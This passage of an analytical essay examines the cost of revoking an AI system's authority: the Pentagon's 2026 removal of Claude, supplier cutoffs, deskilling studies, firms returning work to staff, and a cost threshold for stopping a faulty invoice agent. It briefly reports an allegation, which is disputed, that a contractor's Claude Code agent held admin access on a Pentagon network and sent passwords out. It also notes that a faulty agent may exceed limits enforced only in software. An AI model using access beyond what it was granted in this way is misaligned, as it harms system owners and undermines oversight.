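The case therefore can't show how much time or money a forced switch would have taken. Programmers who prepared for the November deadline did so unnecessarily, and nobody seems to have measured how much time they spent. The case does offer some evidence on whether suppliers use their power to revoke access. OpenAI had a contractual right to leave, control over access and a stated reason to distrust the new owner, yet it kept supplying the models. Perhaps OpenAI got the protections it wanted by giving notice. Clubic repeats other guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, but these are unconfirmed.

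Marlow could face the same uncertainty without dealing with OpenAI directly. If it bought its invoice agent from a software company that used OpenAI's models, a change in the software company's ownership could put the agent at risk. Marlow would have no part in the dispute and might not know which model the agent used.

Other customers have had much less warning. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Windsurf could still get some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, but not enough to meet demand. In five days, Marlow could easily change a model's name in its settings, but it probably couldn't rewrite the agent's instructions, test them on a month of invoices and get the bank's approval for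 a new supplier.

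## What happened when the Pentagon ordered Claude removed?

When the Pentagon decided to drop Anthropic in 2026, it gave itself six months and still finished more than five weeks late. Few customers will be better placed to leave a supplier. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with legal penalties, order its contractors to stop using Claude, and bring in competitors who wanted the work. It also had a stated reason to hurry, because it had declared Anthropic a risk to national security. Windsurf, by comparison, had less than five days to prepare for losing most of its access to Claude.

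### What the two sides disagreed about

By January 2026 Anthropic allowed the US military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that permitted all lawful uses. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records both positions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, called the concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military.

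Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, traces the Pentagon's worry about revocation to the US raid in Venezuela in January 2026. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic asked Palantir, the software company that hosted Claude for the military, whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic describes the question as routine, but Michael began to fear that the software might go down, or refuse a request, during the next operation. He says the department's leaders then realized how dependent they were on one company, with no alternative.

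The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The appeals court that heard a parallel case thought a risk remained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a majority of the judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. The Pentagon therefore still depended on Anthropic for the next version.

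### From the order to the announcement

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the classified networks. Its users there had a little over a year to get used to it, and had probably never used a rival on those networks.

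| Date in 2026 | Days after the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | President Trump orders all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon; Hegseth announces that he will designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 28 February | 1 | The US and Israel attack Iran |
| 3–4 March | 4–5 | Hegseth makes the formal determination; Anthropic receives notice the next day |
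| 8 April | 40 | An appeals court refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | 181 | The six months end; a judge in California strikes down one of two designations |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael says that about 90% of the move is complete |
| 25 September | 210 | The appeals court upholds the other designation |
| 5 October | 220 | The Pentagon states that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

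News reports date the designation to February or March because the announcement came several days before the formal notice. Court records date the notice to 4 March, though Scientific American gives 5 March. The designation allows the Pentagon to exclude a company from sensitive systems and from contractors' work on them, and officials normally reserve it for firms with links to foreign adversaries.

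The deadline is unclear. Six months from the order was 27 August. The department's chief information officer then allowed 180 days from his own memorandum. The district court gives 5 March as the date he sent it, which makes the deadline 1 September, while Bot Mutiny gives 6 March, which makes it 2 September. By September officials were aiming for the end of that month, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all activities related to Anthropic.

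Two court cases ran alongside the removal because Hegseth had used two different laws. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains that Anthropic received a separate notice under each. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The law in that case defines risk more broadly and, in the majority's view, requires no bad motive. According to MeriTalk, the two rulings together allow the Pentagon to keep excluding Claude from its systems and contracts.

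On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). A victory for Anthropic wouldn't necessarily bring Claude back to the Pentagon, since Judge Lin herself accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI vendor.

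### Other agencies stopped within days

Trump ordered every agency to stop immediately but allowed the six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. Many civilian agencies stopped almost at once. On the day of the order, a Friday, the General Services Administration, which provides shared technology to other agencies, announced that it was suspending all Anthropic models on its AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access. Veterans Affairs followed on Tuesday, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the week.

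These were the fast revocations that LeCun and others expect, similar to cancelling Marlow's bank key. At least some of them came before anyone had arranged a fallback. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on Monday it was still telling staff to find out what depended on Claude and to look for alternatives. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. An agency can accept such a pause in many offices for a week or two. But the Pentagon was at war from the day after the order, and it was using Claude to fight.

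Even before the order, a senior official expected the military to take longer to stop using Claude. He told Axios in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that the military would have to replace it in an orderly way, and that doing so quickly would be difficult because competitors were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

### What took the Pentagon months

Replacing the model itself was apparently easy. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir told Scientific American. Replacing everything people had built around Claude was slow.

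Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude was in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for organizing intelligence. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, analysts used Maven to collect satellite images and drone footage, then passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Reuters reported in March, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. Palantir therefore had to choose another model and rebuild parts of its software. Elsewhere in the department, developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift large amounts of data.

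Each replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, calls software changes there "excruciating" and says installing Microsoft Office can take months.

Then people had to learn the new models. Staff who had worked with Claude for months knew which prompts gave bad results and which answers to double-check. Kahn worried that at first they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Marlow's staff would face the same problem, though an invoicing error does much less harm than a targeting error.

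Some staff had no replacement for Claude at first. One official told Reuters that people were using Microsoft Excel to search datasets that Claude had previously searched for them.

Claude had fairly modest authority in these systems. In March, Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot than an independent agent, with no connection to anything that could act in the physical world, such as a weapon. But an organization can become dependent even on a system that has permission to do very little. The removal was slow because analysts had organized their work around Claude's answers, and probably not because officials were searching for forgotten credentials.

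### How the forecasts compare with the outcome

In March one contractor told Reuters that recertifying the systems that ran on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, thought certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon reported that it had finished in a little over seven months.

Removing Claude took more than a month longer than the order allowed, and at least four and a half months less than Saunders estimated for approving a replacement. This doesn't show that Saunders was too pessimistic, because the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude, and an office could do that by going back to Excel without any replacement. The Pentagon didn't disclose in its October statement how many offices did this.

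The Pentagon also had advantages that most customers lack. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, so work on at least one replacement could start right away. The Pentagon also sets its own security requirements and can prioritize urgent approvals, whereas Marlow would have to wait for its bank's approval. But Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that on 8 June, more than three months after the order, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems.

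### Was Claude still in use in late September?

Michael told reporters on 10 September that the move was about 90% complete and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude had been in use as recently as the last week of September or the first days of October, for research, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. They called its use widespread, and multiple sources said it was embedded in Maven. When the BBC asked about this, the Pentagon replied that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

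Most of this is compatible with what Michael said. By his account, a tenth of the work had still not been moved on 10 September, and some of it may have been important. He also didn't say what the 90% measured. If he meant 90% of systems, the remaining 10% could have included some of the most heavily used.

The accounts of Maven are harder to reconcile. Palantir may have made another model the default while some older workflows still sent requests to Claude, in which case both accounts would be partly true. Some of the BBC's sources were former officials and contractors, who may have been describing Maven as they last knew it. But Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic and had an interest in reporting a smooth exit. His account is specific and on the record, but the BBC had several sources, so neither is easy to dismiss. Logs of when each Maven workflow last called Claude could settle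 the matter.

It isn't certain that all use ended in October either. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, his denial was narrower than the October statement. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as answering "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and he also ruled out the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow.

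One possible exception is Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws in software. Michael said in May that the government was handling Mythos separately. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying it around April. If they are right, part of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest was removing the old ones.

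Cancelling Anthropic's contracts would also not have ended access that never depended on them. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* summarizes a WIRED investigation into a contractor who allegedly connected a personal Claude Code account to an unclassified Pentagon network. The agent reportedly had administrative access for about two months, which may not have overlapped with the ban, and appears to have sent passwords to an outside website. Accenture, which employed the contractor, says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit.

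### Why the deadline slipped

The BBC could not establish why the Pentagon missed its deadline. Kahn sees the delay as a sign of technical dependence, because the models "are not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove once integrated. The rebuilding of Maven supports her view. But if Michael is right that Maven moved off Claude months before September, then Maven, the most deeply integrated system known to the public, did not cause the delay.

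The war plausibly slowed the removal too, though the evidence is circumstantial. Officers who relied on Claude to sort intelligence had good reason not to change tools during a campaign, and engineers would have had to alter systems in daily use. But war can also speed up replacement, since it gives officials a reason to approve new tools quickly.

It may also explain an apparent contradiction in the order. Hegseth said that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months, yet he forbade contractors to deal with the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic raised this in court. Judge Lin found it hard to reconcile the declared danger with other government actions, such as a 4 March email telling Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Continued use is weaker evidence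 of insincerity than that email, because an organization can truly fear its supplier and still be unable to do without it for a while. If the fear was genuine, the Pentagon spent 220 days running a risk it had called unacceptable, because stopping at once looked worse.

Reuters reported in March that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still building workflows with it, and that others were preparing to go back to it after a settlement. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting on a deal before the deadline. Contractors were wondering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Others complied because, as one official said, "no one wants to end their career over this".

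The government gave these people some reason to hope. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos in April. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration still divided on 3 September, when the Pentagon had to repeat that the ban stood. Trump met Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had finished removing Claude. Still, the reports of foot-dragging date from the first three weeks after the order, so they are better evidence that the removal started slowly than that it finished late.

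Litigation looks like the weakest explanation. The lawsuits didn't oblige the Pentagon to keep Claude. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, partly because the judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active conflict. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the court's order. The lawsuits probably mattered mostly because they encouraged people who were already waiting for the removal order to be reversed. Technical work and staff reluctance have the best direct evidence, and they would have reinforced each other, since the people with the most to rebuild also had the most reason to wait.

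### Who bore the cost

Companies outside the Pentagon bore much of the expense. Palantir had to rebuild software, and defense contractors had to find out where they used Anthropic's products, report it and start phasing them out. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It made that claim in a lawsuit, and the total includes customers who left because of the designation, so it mostly measures the effect of the designation rather than the cost of the technical removal.

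The Pentagon could have tried a narrower ban. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. Anthropic made a similar choice when it suspended Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't tell who was a foreign national. In both cases, a broad revocation meant the decision-maker didn't have to sort users, but it also took the model away from people who might have been able to keep it.

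The department's main loss was probably staff time. Saunders called the change a substantial expense and "a loss of productivity", and the official whose colleagues had gone back to Excel thought it wasteful.

### What officials say they learned

Michael thinks the Pentagon's reliance on a single model would have been a mistake even without the quarrel with Anthropic. He told reporters in September that the model might have fallen behind its competitors, and soldiers would have been stuck with it. He now wants several suppliers on the same terms.

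He also says the move has "been great". According to Vincent, he claimed that Maven's users like newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and find xAI's Grok far faster than either, but he offered no measurements. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The companies released new versions between the two statements, so both men may have been right.

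Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official attributed the difference to features missing from the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where users couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better. A department can replace a model with an equally good one and still leave its staff with less useful tools than they could have had.

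Having several approved models would have shortened the Pentagon's wait for security reviews. But Palantir would still have had to adapt Maven's prompts and workflows to a new model, even if OpenAI's model had been running on the same network since 2024.

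## Can people take the work back?

When some Pentagon staff lost access to Claude, they went back to searching datasets in Excel. They were still in their jobs and had presumably searched data that way before Claude arrived. A company that plans to fall back on people may have neither advantage, because its staff can leave or move to other jobs while an AI system does the work, as Marlow's clerk did. Those who stay get out of practice, and people who join later never learn the task because an agent already does it. Marlow can hire a replacement for its clerk only as long as other companies still employ people who process invoices by hand.

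### Skills that fade without practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) first set out the skill problem in *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing about industrial operators who watch an automatic system and take over if it fails. To take over, they need the skill to control the process by hand, and to find the fault, they need to understand how the process works. In studies she cited, experienced operators moved the output smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years only monitoring may have become an inexperienced one by the time something goes wrong and they have to take control.

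*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this kind of loss deskilling and says it is simple to treat in principle, by bringing back the practice that AI displaced. It also describes deskilling as easy to see, since people do worse on assessments they used to pass. But the decline shows only if somebody assesses them without the AI, and Marlow has no reason to test a former clerk who now works in sales.

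The best-known evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that began using an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. After its introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

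The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the tool arrived and 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the tool arrived and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

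These results are worrying, but other things changed besides the doctors' skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, so the doctors were much busier and may have been seeing different kinds of patients. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors had hurried. For more than a third of the patients, they also didn't know the reason for the examination.

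*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews the published objections, adds that the average numbers of advanced adenomas and of all adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, and finds this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is good for advanced adenomas, because their average barely changed. It is weaker for adenomas of all kinds, because their average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that only narrowly missed statistical significance.

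The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In the later months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the tool would probably have made up for it. Perhaps they looked less carefully even when it was on, but it is at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

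A newer study comes closer to a revocation because the doctors lost the tool altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters.

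| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the tool was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors had clearly benefited while they had it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have lasted only as long as they kept using AI on other days. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups.) But the Norwegian results don't rule out a lasting loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group had also gained well over a year of general experience since the start, which could hide some deskilling. The last column averages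 the whole phase, so it could also hide a poor first week.

There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that before-and-after comparisons can't separate lost skill from general trends or changes in effort or patients. It proposes introducing a tool to teams in random order. It also notes that nobody has yet measured how long lost skill takes to recover.

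On this evidence, experienced specialists probably don't suffer a large, lasting loss of skill after some months with an AI assistant. But the doctors in both countries still performed every examination themselves, and the AI only highlighted areas on the screen. Marlow's clerk stopped handling invoices completely, so we can't infer from the colonoscopy studies how much she has forgotten.

### People who never learned the task

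Someone who joins Marlow's accounts department after the agent takes over has no old skill to revive. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial of what people learn when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. (Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there.) The participants were 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

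The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin give the figure as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. A likely reason is that the median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the median programmer with AI ran into only one. The programmers with AI also weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

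How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The four people who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been the ones who preferred to ask about concepts.

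The trial lasted about an hour and tested people immediately, so it can't show whether the gap would persist after a year on the job, when a programmer might catch up or fall further behind. Still, the weakness matters if people are the fallback, because anyone who takes over from a faulty agent has to find its mistakes. Marlow's new employee might know how to approve a payment but not how to spot the duplicates.

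In the pilot studies, about a third of the programmers recruited through the first platform and assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. If an organization withdraws an AI tool, its staff may quietly use another one.

Managers can also misjudge what their staff have learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. In the last round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. They had chosen whether to ask, so AI may not have caused the difference. But a manager who judged them by their results with AI would have overestimated how well they would do alone, and managers usually see only results with AI.

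### What happens when access suddenly ends

A sudden ban or outage shows how people cope when they haven't had time to prepare. Studies of these events need to measure the first days separately from the later recovery, because a team that loses half its output for two days has a much smaller problem than one that loses a tenth for a year.

Italy provided such a test when it banned ChatGPT for most of April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by Kreitmeir and Raschky, compared Italian programmers on GitHub with programmers elsewhere. In the first two business days of the ban, Italians who listed an organization on their profile were about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software. Their total activity did not change systematically, and releases soon recovered.

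The same economists reached a different result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Experienced programmers' overall output didn't change systematically during the ban, although they completed slightly fewer routine tasks, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose, so ChatGPT may have been hindering them. *Beyond Code* (2025) instead found that productivity among Italian open-source developers fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

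The three analyses use different measures and groups of programmers, and together they don't even establish whether output rose or fell. None of them found lasting damage. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, points out that the ban was short, not all the programmers had been using ChatGPT, and some may have got around it with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. So part of the quick recovery may have come from people getting ChatGPT back.

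The ban is also old evidence. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so nobody had had time to forget how to program, and few employers could have reorganized their staff around it. Marlow would lose the system that does the invoices, whereas the Italians lost an assistant that some of them used for some of their work.

Outages in 2025 and 2026 came after people had started to rely on AI much more. But someone who expects the service back by the afternoon may sensibly do something else while they wait, so the output lost in an outage can overstate how much people need AI to do the work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) uses diaries to study how knowledge workers experience the withdrawal of language models. Diaries are well suited to finding where work gets stuck, but less suited to measuring how much output a whole company loses.

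Experiments can measure more precisely what happens in the first few minutes after people lose AI help. In one of the randomized trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading comprehension questions. About half had AI help at first and then lost it. Everyone did the last three questions without AI, and those who had lost it got 76% right, compared with 89% for the others. The group that lost AI help also skipped more questions, so part of the gap came from giving up. Earlier experiments with math problems showed the same pattern.

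*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm in another randomized experiment. People who had used AI to work out the cause of a problem later answered questions about it without AI. Prior AI use didn't make their answers worse, and those with less education did modestly better. The results may differ because these participants answered questions about a problem they had already worked on, while those in the reading trial faced new ones. If so, staff who lose an AI tool should find it easier to finish open cases than to start new ones. Both experiments measured only the short term, so they don't show whether the difficulty would last an hour or a month.

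### Employers that returned work to people

The record on Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is less dramatic than the often-cited account that it replaced its customer service staff with AI and had to bring them back. Gizmodo reports the company's claims that chatbots were handling two thirds of customer service conversations within a month of their introduction, and that they were doing the work of 700 agents. Klarna's workforce fell from 3,800 to 2,000, which its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, attributed to people leaving, not layoffs. All these figures come from Klarna, and the fall in headcount covers the whole company, not just customer service.

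In May 2025, after a hiring pause of more than a year, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes the trial he was starting, in which customer service workers log in remotely, much as Uber drivers do. He hoped these workers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna already used through outside firms.

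Klarna had therefore never stopped using people for customer service, and the trial would partly replace one group of human agents with another. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring these freelancers. The chief executive's admission that quality was lower is credible because it embarrassed him. But he was announcing a trial, so the case can't show how long it takes to rebuild a department, or whether Klarna could handle all its customers without AI.

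The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course more clearly. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025) reports 90 planned job cuts in total, including these 45. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August the bank confirmed to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, that it had been wrong to consider the 45 jobs unnecessary. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

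According to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*, the bank said that AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, but the union disputed this. Even if the bank was right, that is only about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 workers, which seems too few to make them all unnecessary unless the calls were very long.

The reversal took only weeks and was probably easy. The employees had received redundancy notices but could stay in their jobs, move to other jobs in the bank, or leave. Those who stayed still knew the work. A year later, the bank would have had a harder time, because those people would have been working elsewhere and their replacements would have needed training. The bank also changed course under pressure from a union and a tribunal, and Marlow's lone clerk would have had neither on her side.

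### Which work people can resume, and how soon

People can usually resume a task at once if they still do some of it or did it until recently, and if the workload hasn't grown much. The bank's call staff, the Norwegian doctors and most of the Italian programmers were in this position, as was Marlow while its clerk still paid the larger invoices. People who resume a task may be slow for the first few days and may skip hard cases that they would once have worked through.

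Staff need training if they have been away from the task long enough to forget it, if the procedures have changed, or if they never learned it. Pentagon staff needed time even to get used to a different model. Nobody has good figures for how long people take to relearn office work after an AI system has done it for a year, but even a short period of slow work can leave a backlog that takes time to clear. Suppose Marlow brings its clerk back from sales, and for two weeks she needs 12 minutes per invoice instead of six. In an eight-hour day she processes 40 of the 60 that arrive, so after ten working days 200 are waiting. Once she is back to full speed, she can process 80 a day, 20 more than arrive, so she needs another ten working days to clear the backlog.

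Retraining staff isn't enough if the work has grown beyond what they can handle without the agent. If Marlow expanded while the agent was doing the invoices and now receives 300 a day, processing them at the clerk's old speed would take 30 hours of work a day, so Marlow would need four people instead of one. If Klarna's claim is accurate, taking back everything its chatbots do would require about 700 human agents. Unless it has been paying to keep spare staff, an organization in this position can restore only part of the service at first and has to decide which part. Marlow's clerk could start with the invoices due soonest, while the other vendors wait.

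## When does revoking cost more than it seems worth, and what lowers the cost?

A manager at Marlow who suspects that the invoice agent is faulty has to weigh a possible fault against the weeks of late payments that revoking the agent's authority would certainly cause. A short formula describes most of this choice.

### A rule for when to revoke

Let p be the probability that the delegation is harmful, and L the loss that revoking now would avoid if it is harmful. The revocation cost is C + B, where C is the work of cutting off and replacing the agent, and B is the benefit the organization goes without in the meantime. Revoking saves pL on average, so it is worthwhile when pL exceeds C + B, which means p exceeds the threshold p* = (C + B)/L. If p is below p*, leaving the agent running is better on average.

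Marlow is too small to handle large sums, so the next example is a national distributor that uses the same kind of agent to pay thousands of vendors. All the figures are invented.

| The distributor's situation | Loss the manager counts as avoidable | C + B | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is new and staff still do most of the work | $50m | $0.5m | 1% |
| The agent does everything and the staff have moved on | $50m | $10m | 20% |
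| The same, but revoking now would avoid only half the loss | $25m | $10m | 40% |
| The same, and other people would bear half of what remains | $12.5m | $10m | 80% |

At first, the manager should stop the agent if she thinks there is more than a 1% chance that it is harmful. By the last row, she would leave it running even if she thought the chance was 75%. The agent is no safer than before, and a fault could still do $50m of damage. If C + B then rose above $12.5m, she would not stop the agent even if she were certain of the fault.

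Revoking may avoid only half the loss, because the fault has already been running for weeks or because queued payments will go through anyway. The manager may ignore half of the loss that revoking would avoid, because that half falls on vendors and customers.

The same distortion can work in the other direction, leading an outsider with the power to revoke to use it too readily. When the US government suspended Claude Fable 5, Anthropic and its customers bore most of the disruption. Someone who would bear all of a $50m loss but only a tenth of a $10m revocation cost would gain from revoking once the chance of the loss exceeded 2%, but the right threshold for everyone together would be 20%.

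A high threshold can be justified. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, the economist Oliver Williamson (2009) proposes presuming that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative and introduce it at an expected net gain, counting the cost of the change. By this test, a distributor that estimates a 15% chance of harm is right to keep its agent when the threshold is 20%, provided the calculation includes everyone's losses. B is large partly because the agent does valuable work, but a large C can't be justified that way, because nobody benefits from the hours that staff spend looking for forgotten keys.

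### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats revocation as all or nothing, but the distributor could stop the agent from making large payments and let it continue with small ones. If such a cap cost $1m and avoided $40m of the $50m loss, it would be worthwhile at any probability of harm above 2.5%. Full revocation would cost another $9m and avoid another $10m, so it would be better than the cap only if the probability exceeded 90%. The bank has to enforce the cap, though, because a faulty agent may be able to exceed a limit that exists only in the distributor's software.

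The rule also leaves out what the manager could learn by waiting. Suppose she puts the chance of harm at 25%, just above the 20% threshold. Revoking at once has an expected gain of $2.5m (a quarter of $50m, minus $10m). But an auditor could tell her within a day whether the fault is real, and a real fault would do $1m of damage in that day. If she waits, she pays the $10m only if the fault is real, and her expected gain is $9.75m (a quarter of $39m, which is $50m minus the $10m and the $1m).

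Waiting for an audit before revoking is a bad idea when damage comes quickly. If a real fault could do $40m of damage during the audit, revoking afterwards would save only as much as it cost, so the expected gain from waiting would be zero. Knight Capital lost its money in about 45 minutes, which left no time for an audit.

Pausing the agent can be better than either revoking its authority or letting it keep running. If a one-day pause costs $200,000, the manager can pause the agent, wait for the auditor and then decide. The expected gain is $9.8m, regardless of how quickly the damage would have occurred. This requires an agent that can stop cleanly and resume without repeating or losing payments, which many agent frameworks don't guarantee.

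Managers rarely have a reliable figure for p, but they can estimate C + B and L, work out the threshold, and ask what evidence would persuade them that harm was that likely. If the threshold is 80%, a worrying audit or a few complaints probably won't persuade them. The organization will then tend to act only after the harm is obvious, when less of it can be prevented.

### Why the cost rises with use

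In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general and called it the dilemma of control. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his description of the later stage, by which time people can see that they need to change the technology but doing so has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming".

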